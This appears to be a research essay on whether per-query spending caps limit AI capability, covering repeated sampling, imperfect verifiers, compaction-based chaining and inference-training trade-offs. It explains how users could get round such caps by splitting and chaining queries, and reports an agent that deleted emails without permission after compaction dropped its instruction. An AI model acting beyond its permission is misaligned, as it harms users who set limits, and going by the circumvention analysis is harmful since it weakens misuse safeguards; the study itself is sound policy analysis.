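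The average success rate matters to someone with many tasks, such as a tester running a benchmark. For a user with one task, what matters is p, the chance that a single attempt at that task succeeds. If p is 1%, a few hundred attempts will probably be enough, even if the benchmark average rises slowly with more attempts. If p is one in a billion, a few hundred attempts will almost certainly fail, even if the benchmark score is good.

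### Recognising the right answer

A problem counts as solved under coverage if any attempt is right, but the user still has to find the right answer. With a perfect verifier, such as a proof checker or a login page that accepts only the right password, more attempts can only help.

A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some right ones mostly adds to the cost. If it rejects half of the right answers at random, the user needs about twice as many attempts. But it can reject the same correct solution every time. Brown and colleagues checked 122 programming-competition problems and found that 35 had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct.

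Without a verifier, a user can take a vote by keeping the most common answer. This works when the right answer is the most common one, and then a modest number of attempts is usually enough. If the right answer appears 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. On maths problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased a Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, Brown and colleagues found that the largest improvement from any voting or scoring method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already do fairly well, but does little for a task it has a 1% chance of getting right.

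Most practical verifiers fall between a perfect check and a vote. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also a share f of wrong ones. A random attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. So:

P(an accepted answer is right) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts, k, does not appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts some answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct. With p = 1% and f = 1%, the result is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about one half.

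Iyengar gives the exact chance that a user ends up with a right answer after k attempts, if the user picks at random among the accepted ones. With this verifier, it is the limit above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. For p = f = 1%, the results are:

| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
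| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 299 | 95.0% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50.3% |

The flaw hardly matters at ten attempts, because the verifier has probably not yet accepted anything wrong, but by 299 attempts nearly half the final answers are wrong. The effect depends on the size of f relative to p. An accepted answer is right 99% of the time when p is 1% and f is 0.01%, but only 1% of the time when those values are swapped. A user therefore needs a better verifier when a cap makes success rarer.

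In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on short programming tasks. They let models try repeatedly until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. As a result, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

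When a wrong answer does harm, it is better to stop early. In many of the paper's settings, the best number of attempts was below ten, even when computation was free. The figures for one Llama model show why. On each attempt, the model had an 87% chance of solving an easy task and a 13% chance of solving a hard one. Easy tasks made up 58% of the set. A quarter of wrong solutions passed the basic tests. By the formula above, a passing solution was right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% on a hard one. Solutions to easy tasks usually pass at the first attempt, so a task that has already failed is probably hard. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile on average but a third is not.

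The study's main limitation is that it covered only short programming tasks with tests written by people. But the mathematical limit applies to any verifier that accepts wrong answers at random, and a user can exceed it only with a better verifier.

Later work has tried adding more language models as judges. *FUSE* (2026) combines several verifiers without needing any answers already marked right or wrong. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the limit whenever it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. If voting raised the share of right answers accepted from 80% to 84%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 36%, a smaller share of the accepted answers would be right. The condition held for real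 judges on the maths benchmark, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

A verifier that gives scores can do better than one that only accepts or rejects. If the user keeps the highest-scoring answer, the limit depends on how often the highest scores go to right answers. Iyengar notes that this rate could be higher or lower than the average among accepted answers. It is lower if a few wrong answers look especially convincing.

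The user can also test several answers in the real world, but testing can be expensive. If each attempt costs b dollars, each check costs v dollars and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is (b + v) / p. With a $1 cap, a 1% chance of success and a free automatic check, that is $100. If every answer needs a $1,000 laboratory test, it is about $100,000, nearly all of it for testing. Failed checks may also have consequences, since an unsuccessful break-in can alert the defenders. A per-query cap therefore hinders misuse more where checking is slow, expensive or risky than where a computer can check thousands of attempts automatically.

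### One deep attempt or several shallow ones?

To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers compare one long attempt with several short ones at the same total spending. Their results conflict, partly because they produce the long attempt in different ways.

*L1* (2025) trained models to reason to a chosen length. At the same total number of tokens, voting over several attempts was almost always worse than longer reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) pushed models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped. With 16,000 tokens, several parallel lines of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than this forced extension. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had models write a series of complete solutions, showing them the earlier ones each time. Independent solutions did better on competition mathematics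 and programming, and one suggested reason is that a model explores less once it has seen its previous answer.

The best split also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) compared revising an answer repeatedly with starting afresh, using Google's older PaLM 2. The model did best on easy questions when it used the whole budget for revision, and on harder ones when it combined the two methods by revising several separate answers. Choosing the mixture by difficulty outperformed purely parallel attempts with as little as a quarter of the computation.

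McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and much larger budgets, using the attempts from their main study. They compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. They averaged the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Total budget, in tokens | One deep attempt | Ten shallow attempts | Gain, in points | Total budget at which ten attempts start to win |
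|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, the model works in a computing environment where its files and earlier results persist, and it has to start that work over in each new attempt. The FrontierMath gain, a third of a problem, is too small to mean much.

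The last column shows the per-query cap below which splitting hurts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 each. A user whose cap allowed more than that per query would lose nothing, on average, by sending ten capped queries instead of one ten times as long. The per-query threshold is 2,300 tokens on HealthBench, 0.5 to 1 million on TerminalBench, about 1 million on FrontierMath and 2.3 to 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

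At The Decoder's figure of $85 for 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Opus, even the largest of these, 3 million tokens, would cost about $2.55. Prices vary with the model and the work, but a $100 cap would be far above the level at which splitting hurt on any of the five benchmarks. A $1 cap might be below that level for software work.

These figures assume that the user can recognise a successful attempt. That is realistic for software with good tests, but on open questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, the 18.9-point gain is the most a user could expect. The figures may also understate how well shallow attempts can work, because these were long attempts cut off early, and a model told that it had a smaller budget might have used it better.

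Grading errors could also have exaggerated the gains, because a language model marked both question-and-answer benchmarks and ten attempts give it ten chances to pass a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared the grader with two stronger models and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, which could add at most about half a point over ten attempts. The grader was much noisier on HealthBench, where it overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1 and underrated about as many. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. That would be true of an average, but counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes favours errors that raise a score. Some of the 28.3-point gain may therefore come from grading errors.

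On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. The three newest models did worse with ten shallow attempts than with one deep attempt on FrontierMath, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. This is weak evidence of a trend because there were so few models and FrontierMath problems. If the trend continues, independent attempts will become a poorer substitute for a long one, and a given cap will restrict users of newer models more.

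## Can a long piece of work be carried from one capped query to the next?

Parallel sampling loses whatever an unsuccessful attempt has worked out, because no attempt sees another's results. Serial chaining keeps those results by having each query read a record of the work so far, continue from there and write an updated record for the next query. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' puzzle about two chains of links, voting over attempts of just under half the necessary length did not help. If each attempt could write down the point it had reached, three in a row would be enough to solve the puzzle.

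Long agent runs already carry work forward through compaction, which replaces the full history with a summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of such runs, no longer a last resort. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) examined how popular agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do it. These agents build each new summary on the last. Summarizing the full history again each time would be slow and expensive. With Anthropic's Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

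Some of the results that a cap might prevent therefore already came from chained work, including AISI's runs of up to 100 million tokens and the improved attack on AES. The AES work produced a billion tokens of output, roughly a thousand times what a million-token window can hold. Under a per-query cap, the user's own scaffold, rather than the provider's software, would have to pass the work from one query to the next.

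### What it costs to carry the work forward

Each query in a chain has to pay for reading the record, writing the next one and doing some new work, all under the cap. Let C be the cap, h the cost per query of reading and writing the record, and W the total cost of the new work. Then:

h = (record tokens × input price) + (update tokens × output price)

queries needed = W / (C − h)

total cost = W × C / (C − h)

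If a model is priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a task that needs 10 million tokens of new work costs $100 without a cap, ignoring overhead. If the record is 50,000 tokens long and each query replaces 5,000 tokens of it, reading the record costs 10 cents and writing the update costs 5 cents, so h is 15 cents.

| Cap per query | Left for new work | Queries needed | Total cost |
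|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9.85 | 11 | $102 |
| $1 | $0.85 | 118 | $118 |
| $0.30 | $0.15 | 667 | $200 |
| $0.20 | $0.05 | 2,000 | $400 |
| $0.15 or less | Nothing | No number suffices | Not applicable |

The cap has little effect until it comes close to the cost of carrying the record. A cap of ten times that cost adds 11% to the bill, and a cap of twice that cost doubles the bill. In this example, lowering the cap from $10 to $1 adds $16, while lowering it from 30 cents to 20 cents adds $200.

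Chained queries have to run one after another, so their running times add up. At 65 tokens a second, the speed that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Fable 5, 10 million tokens of work take about 43 hours with or without a cap. Updating the record adds two and a half hours under the $1 cap. Under the 20-cent cap it adds another 43 hours, because half of each query's output then goes to the record.

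How low a cap must be to matter depends on how the user keeps the record. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, h falls from 15 cents to 6. The job then costs $143 under the 20-cent cap and is possible even under the 15-cent cap, for $167. But caching covers only the text before the first change, so a change near the top of the record loses most of the discount. A smaller record helps more reliably. With a 5,000-token record and 500-token updates, h is 1.5 cents, and the job costs $111 under the 15-cent cap. If the model instead rewrites all 50,000 tokens every time, h rises to 60 cents, and the job costs $250 under the $1 cap.

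The context window also limits how much the record can cost. Even if every query filled a million-token window, at about $12.50 each time, a $100 cap would leave $87.50 for new work. A $100,000 project like the attack on HAWK would then take 1,143 queries and cost about $114,000, or 14% more than without the cap, provided that the work could be handed over in writing at all.

Real agents complicate the formula because they reread their conversation at every step. An agent that starts afresh from a short record has less to reread, which can save more than the record costs. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real software faults, with the agent compacting its context whenever it reached 18,000 tokens. At list prices, the total bill fell from $420 to $296 for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose from $168 to $189 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 89 command-line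 tasks, the same setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's bill from $49 to $90.

### What the record leaves out

A chain of queries works only if the record passed between them holds what later queries need. Belcak and colleagues ran the strictest test of this. Their agent took one action, observed the result, updated a written description of the state of the work, and discarded the rest of the conversation. It then chose its next action using only the task and that description.

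Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of the software faults and 51.8% of the command-line tasks in this way, compared with 70.0% and 47.2% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4% on the software faults and from 87.6% to 84.3% on the command-line tasks, where the drop was three tasks out of 89. In a typical task, the largest context was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. An exchange of that length would cost less than 25 cents at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so a cap of $1 per query would rarely have interfered.

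These tasks were fairly short, though. With the full history kept, a typical conversation reached 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, which fits easily into one context window. The test shows that frequent handovers do little harm in tasks of this length, but it doesn't cover work that needs thousands of them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the work partway through, and had one of twelve models condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5.

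The loss depended on where the progress was stored. The agent's changes to the files survived in the coding tasks, but most of what it had found in the search tasks existed only in the conversation.

| Point of interruption | Search, from a summary | Coding, from a summary | Coding, from the files alone | Coding, starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
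| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Performance on search tasks fell as the evidence to be summarised grew, while performance on coding tasks rose as more of the work was saved in files. A user who runs a scaffold can keep files between queries for almost nothing. A cap should therefore do less harm to work that leaves its progress in files, such as writing software, than to an investigation that a model conducts mostly in its reasoning.

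The test's losses are larger than a user would have to accept, for several reasons. The coding histories averaged 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, depending on the point of interruption, so a summary a tenth as long had only a few hundred tokens. The agent also had no more actions left than the original successful run had needed, so it could fail by repeating some work, whereas a user under a per-query cap could send another query. Some of the drop may also be chance, because an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three trials but would still fail one later run in ten.

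*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three kinds of longer project: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. At the lowest setting, the OpenAI models compacted their work 15 to 28 times per run on average. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the research papers with frequent compaction and about 0.60 with less. There were only two runs per task in each configuration, but the newer models' results suggest that repeated handovers need not ruin a large project when its output is saved on disk.

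The summaries did lose rules. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. Keeping such instructions in a separate list preserved over 90% of them.

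Summaries tend to preserve the goal of a task and lose the restrictions on how to pursue it, which is unhelpful for a cap. Someone who wants a harmful result and doesn't care how the model gets it would lose little by splitting the work across queries, while a legitimate user who does the same might find that the agent no longer follows an important restriction.

A chain of queries may also lose the model's hidden reasoning. When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning before the model wrote its summary, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though two other models did as well as before. A chain can avoid some of this loss if the model writes the record itself before the query ends, while it still has access to its reasoning.

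Some information cannot fit into a short record. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report any one of them. Random tosses can't be compressed, so a record of fixed length eventually has to omit some. Tirmazi and colleagues generalised this by proving that the shortest sufficient record is as long as the shortest message that would let someone else answer the same questions. Current models also fall far short of what that limit allows. After Anthropic's compaction service condensed a list of 15,000 items, a model did little better than guessing when asked whether particular items had been on the list. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did much better in the same space.

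Saving the full log in a file and looking up the part that matters solves the coin-toss problem. The cost of each query then covers reading a few lines instead of the whole history. That doesn't help when a task depends on nearly everything at once, or when the agent doesn't know what it has forgotten. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents did worse with compressed histories than with full ones, even when they could look up earlier information again. Performance fell more on longer tasks as the space for the history shrank. But models can learn to write better records. In *CompactionRL* (2026), training on the summaries themselves led models to keep more useful detail and repeat less work.

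### How mistakes build up

A mistake in the record can affect every query that follows. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of introducing an error that ruins the work. A chain of n queries then succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ. In the $100 example, the chance of success is 90% under the $10 cap (11 queries), 31% under the $1 cap (118 queries), and almost zero under the 20-cent cap (2,000 queries). With a low cap, the number of handovers can therefore be a bigger problem than the money spent on them.

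If the user can recognise a failed result, the job is still affordable under the $1 cap. Starting again after each failure would cost about $385 per success on average. Checking the work along the way is usually cheaper. If a 5-cent test at the end of each query caught every serious error before it reached the record, the job would take 125 queries and $125, plus the cost of repeating the few that failed. This works for software with good tests, but not for a line of research whose first mistake becomes apparent only at the end.

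Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same reasoning to show how much a small gain in reliability is worth. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no later step corrects an error, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable chain about ten times as long.

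In practice, the error rate also changed as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but its chance of getting every total right through the fifteenth step was below 50%. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, and found that models made more mistakes when their history contained more of them. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

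Handing over a short record can help because it keeps earlier mistakes and false starts out of the next query. But the record can also present a guess as fact. Chen and colleagues compared failed runs with the summaries they relied on and found that 57% of the runs that ended early had a summary that presented an open question as settled. Without the original conversation, the agent had no obvious reason to reconsider.

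### A million steps with no mistakes

Very small queries can be extremely reliable on some kinds of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could rarely solve the puzzle in one go with more than five or six discs, which take 31 and 63 moves respectively.

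Meyerson and colleagues gave each query a single move to make. It received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. They repeated each query until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then passed the winning position to the next step. If each reply is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins with a lead of k votes is:

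pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each reply is right 99.9% of the time, a million-step chain would almost certainly fail without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes at every step raises the chance of success to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability stays affordable as the task gets longer.

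The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. At the $10 output price in the earlier example, 750 tokens cost three quarters of a cent. The whole job needed more than three million replies, but even a very low spending cap on each reply would not have prevented it.

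Larger queries would have made this method worse. At 99% accuracy per move, a query that makes 100 moves gets them all right 37% of the time, and one that makes 1,000 does so about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting would be hopeless on sequences that long, but it takes only a few extra replies when each query makes a single move.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to being split across many small queries. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no query had to work one out. The positions of the 20 discs form a short record that contains everything needed for the next step. All the moves are about equally easy, and answers can be checked for an exact match, so votes are easy to count. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they left open how a system should divide up a task that nobody has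 planned.

The method can fail on a slightly different puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) again supplied the strategy and gave each query one move. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution has only 195 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini never completed it, even with voting. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so more votes didn't help, and the model had no way to detect the mistake in the next query.

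Pushkin and Abbé fixed much of this by having the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, so that it could spot a bad move by its consequences. The success rate with 13 pieces rose from zero to 76%. The difficult moves also differed from model to model, so a second model might have helped. Both remedies would fit under a modest cap, but they show that parts of a task can need more context than the smallest query provides. If one of those parts needs more than the cap allows and the model can't write down its partial progress, the work can't continue past that point.

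### The unit distance problem

Research is harder to divide, because nobody knows the steps in advance. A mathematical result from 2026 offers some evidence that it can be divided. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that grid-based arrangements were essentially the best. Mathematicians worked on the conjecture for nearly 80 years before OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved it. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

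Users then obtained the result from GPT-5.5, which was already public. Noam Brown described how they did it in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). Asking directly for a disproof didn't work. One user asked the model to list approaches to the problem, picked a promising one and told the model to explore it further. After enough rounds of this, the model arrived at the disproof. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* also reported that a researcher had reproduced the proof with a public model.

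This was serial chaining with a person as the scaffold. Brown argued that a program could do the same by asking the model for a list of strategies and having it investigate each one. He guessed that this would cost roughly $1,000 to $100,000 with GPT-5.5. Under a cap of $100 per query, that would take 10 to 1,000 queries, ignoring overhead. He added that each new generation of models might cut the cost of such a result by a factor of ten or a hundred.

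The main weakness of this evidence is that the users already knew the conjecture was false and could recognise the right approach when it appeared in a list. That knowledge can make the search much cheaper. Suppose that finding the proof takes three choices in a row, with ten options each time, and that exploring an option costs $10. Someone who knows the right choices explores three options, for $30. A program that has to try everything may explore as many as 1,110, for $11,100, unless it can spot dead ends early. Brown's guess allows for a broad search, but nobody had run one, and the top of his range is a hundred times the bottom.

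A stronger test would use a problem whose answer nobody knows. OpenAI did this with a later public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture after it had been open for more than half a century. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the model needed little more than encouragement not to give up. This result avoids the objection about known answers, but it doesn't show that a chain of small, capped queries would have found the proof. Brown himself said that methods of continuing a model's work beyond one context window are still very limited.

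## Is there a point at which ability depends only on spending?

If users can combine capped queries with little loss, the ability they get from a model depends on their total budget, not on the cap. In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Noam Brown and the AI researcher Francois Chaubard discussed the extreme case, a point at which intelligence is "purely a function of inference" and anyone can buy as much of it as they can afford. A developer might then cap a model at $10 per query, but a user who combined enough queries could spend $1,000 or $1 million and would in effect have a more capable model than the one the developer released.

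Brown also told No Priors that a model's capability is now basically a function of the money put into it. That statement could mean any of four things:

- More spending improves results on some tasks.
- The improvement continues, without a plateau, at budgets that someone could afford.
- A weaker model with enough spending matches a stronger one.
- Any task yields to enough spending.

AISI's performance curves clearly show that more spending helps on some tasks. The other three claims matter more for a cap, and the evidence for them is mixed.

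### A forgotten date and a Sudoku

Brown gave No Priors two extreme examples. Someone who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born, and can't look it up, will do no better after a week of thought than after five seconds. Similarly, a little reasoning helps models recall a fact, but a week of it would add nothing. At the other extreme, anyone can solve a Sudoku by filling in numbers at random, checking them against the rules and starting again if they break one. With enough time, even a very weak model would succeed. Brown placed every other task between the two.

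The Sudoku method works for any task with a finite set of possible answers and a perfect verifier. If there are N possible answers and at least one is right, a program that tries each once will succeed within N attempts. This covers passwords of a given length and mathematical proofs up to a given length, because a computer can list and check every candidate.

Lincoln's birthday, like a Sudoku, has a finite set of possible answers. A 200-year span contains about 73,000 dates, so someone who could check every guess would find the right one within about 73,000 tries. The main difference is that a Sudoku's rules are enough to check a solution, whereas nothing about a date shows whether it is Lincoln's birthday.

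For a large class of tasks, enough spending always works, but this is equally true of a program that picks answers at random, so we learn very little about AI models from it. The spending needed can also be impractically large. A Sudoku with 30 numbers already filled in has 51 empty squares, which gives 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways to complete it. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second could need about 10²⁹ years. Each extra empty square multiplies the work by nine, so the work grows exponentially with the number of empty squares. Ordinary Sudoku programs finish in a fraction of a second because they abandon a partial solution as soon as two numbers conflict.

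### How training changes the cost

What matters in practice is how steeply the cost rises as tasks get harder. Suppose a task takes d correct choices in a row, a model makes each choice correctly with probability q, and the user finds out only at the end whether the result is right. One attempt succeeds with probability qᵈ, so the average number of attempts is 1/qᵈ. At $1 per attempt, the average cost of a success is:

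| Choices in a row | Model right 50% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,024 | $9 | $1.67 |
| 20 | $1 million | $87 | $2.79 |
| 40 | $1.1 trillion | $7,500 | $7.78 |

The cost grows exponentially in every column, but at very different rates. Going from 20 choices to 40 puts the task beyond any budget for the weakest model but adds only about $5 for the strongest. A user with $10,000 can pay for all three tasks with either of the better models, but for only the shortest task with the weakest.

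Checking each step can help as much as better training. If the user could test each choice before moving on, even the weakest model would get through 20 choices in about 40 tries.

Brown similarly told Chaubard that a million monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce something useful but take a very long time, and that training helps by focusing the search on promising directions. Chaubard objected that a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow way of putting a list in order, would never reason its way to merge sort, a much faster one. Brown agreed that it probably wouldn't, and said this was why developers train models on diverse data. But he added that if the model had any chance of stumbling on merge sort, the discovery would be easy to recognise because the list would be sorted so much faster.

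*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reached a related conclusion in a simplified mathematical model. The average failure rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, as Schaeffer and colleagues had found, but more training increased the exponent, up to a point. Training therefore makes later attempts more valuable, as well as improving the first.

The history of language models fits this pattern. Brown said that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, could do little more with $10 million than with $10 or even $1. He and Chaubard also discussed how combining a thousand GPT-3 queries would not have produced anything substantially more intelligent than GPT-3. A per-query spending cap would therefore have had almost no effect on what the model could do.

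### How much inference replaces how much training?

If a weaker model could always match a stronger one with more spending on inference, releasing the weaker model would amount to releasing both. Researchers have tried to estimate how much additional inference computation makes up for a given reduction in training computation. They usually express this trade-off in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

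Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that one or two orders more inference could replace about one order of training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that techniques and fields vary too much for a precise general figure. The philosopher Toby Ord turned such estimates into a rule of thumb. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote:

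effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

By this rule, making up for a tenfold cut in training takes about 25 times as much inference, which is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found the same figure using benchmark data. The work was part of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and does not necessarily represent the institute's views. If the rate held at every scale, a job that costs $10 with a strong model would cost about $250 with a model trained with a tenth of the computation, $6,300 with a hundredth and $158,000 with a thousandth. With a cap of $100 per query, and ignoring the cost of combining queries, those jobs would take 3,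 63 and 1,580 queries.

The figure of 1.4 is less solid than its agreement with Ord's rule suggests. It comes from one comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models in the higher training band used 111,300 tokens, and those with about a tenth of the training used 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of about 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that one order of magnitude of training was worth about one order of magnitude of inference.

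Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the standard approximation that computation per token is proportional to a model's size. A model trained with less computation is usually smaller, so each token it produces takes less computation. If developers scale model size and training data equally, a model trained with a tenth of the computation is about 3.2 times smaller. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation. A weaker model might therefore need less computation to catch up than the figure of 25 implies, at least on questions like these.

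On harder tasks, a smaller model may never catch up with a larger one, even with more spending on inference. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, the larger trained with nine times as much computation. The larger model scored higher at every budget. It also gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the hardest benchmarks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model, where extra inference was a better use of computation than extra training only if the task was easy enough and the verifier was good. The advantage of extra inference shrank as the task got harder.

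METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes some reason to believe that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any level of spending. Part of the evidence is the finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models progressed mainly by doing work that older ones could not do reliably. METR contrasts this with a case in which each new model simply does the same work for a tenth of the cost. The new model's performance curve would then have the same shape as its predecessor's, shifted to the left, and the older model could match it with ten times the spending.

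The evidence is mixed. Users guided GPT-5.5 to a disproof of the unit distance conjecture that a stronger internal model had found first. But GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra did in every completed run. Nobody has shown that Sol would still fail with a thousand times the budget, but we can't infer that it would succeed from an exchange rate between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that the two can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

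### What has happened to the plateaus?

Under Ord's rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ if its user spent 10,000 times as much on inference. Ord saw plateaus as the main obstacle, because many techniques of the time stopped helping beyond some level of spending. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computation might not have been able to use most of it. Getting past a plateau took substantial work by researchers, which spending on inference could not replace.

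Ord also warned that the obstacle might not last. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off. He expected the largest gains on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively and on tasks that take people a long time.

Results since then have largely followed that prediction. In AISI's 2026 tests of command-line work and hacking, most models were still improving at the largest budgets. Brown told No Priors that GPT-5.5, with a reasonably good scaffold, could work for weeks before it stopped improving on some benchmarks. On these tasks, performance now levels off only at budgets larger than testers can afford, and possibly larger than most users would spend.

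On other tasks, such as the clinical questions in HealthBench, models still level off early. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every half-year period, although the budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time. That analysis compared different models using different numbers of tokens, rather than giving one model progressively more tokens. A low score at a high token count may come from an inefficient model, so the peak doesn't show where any single model stops improving.

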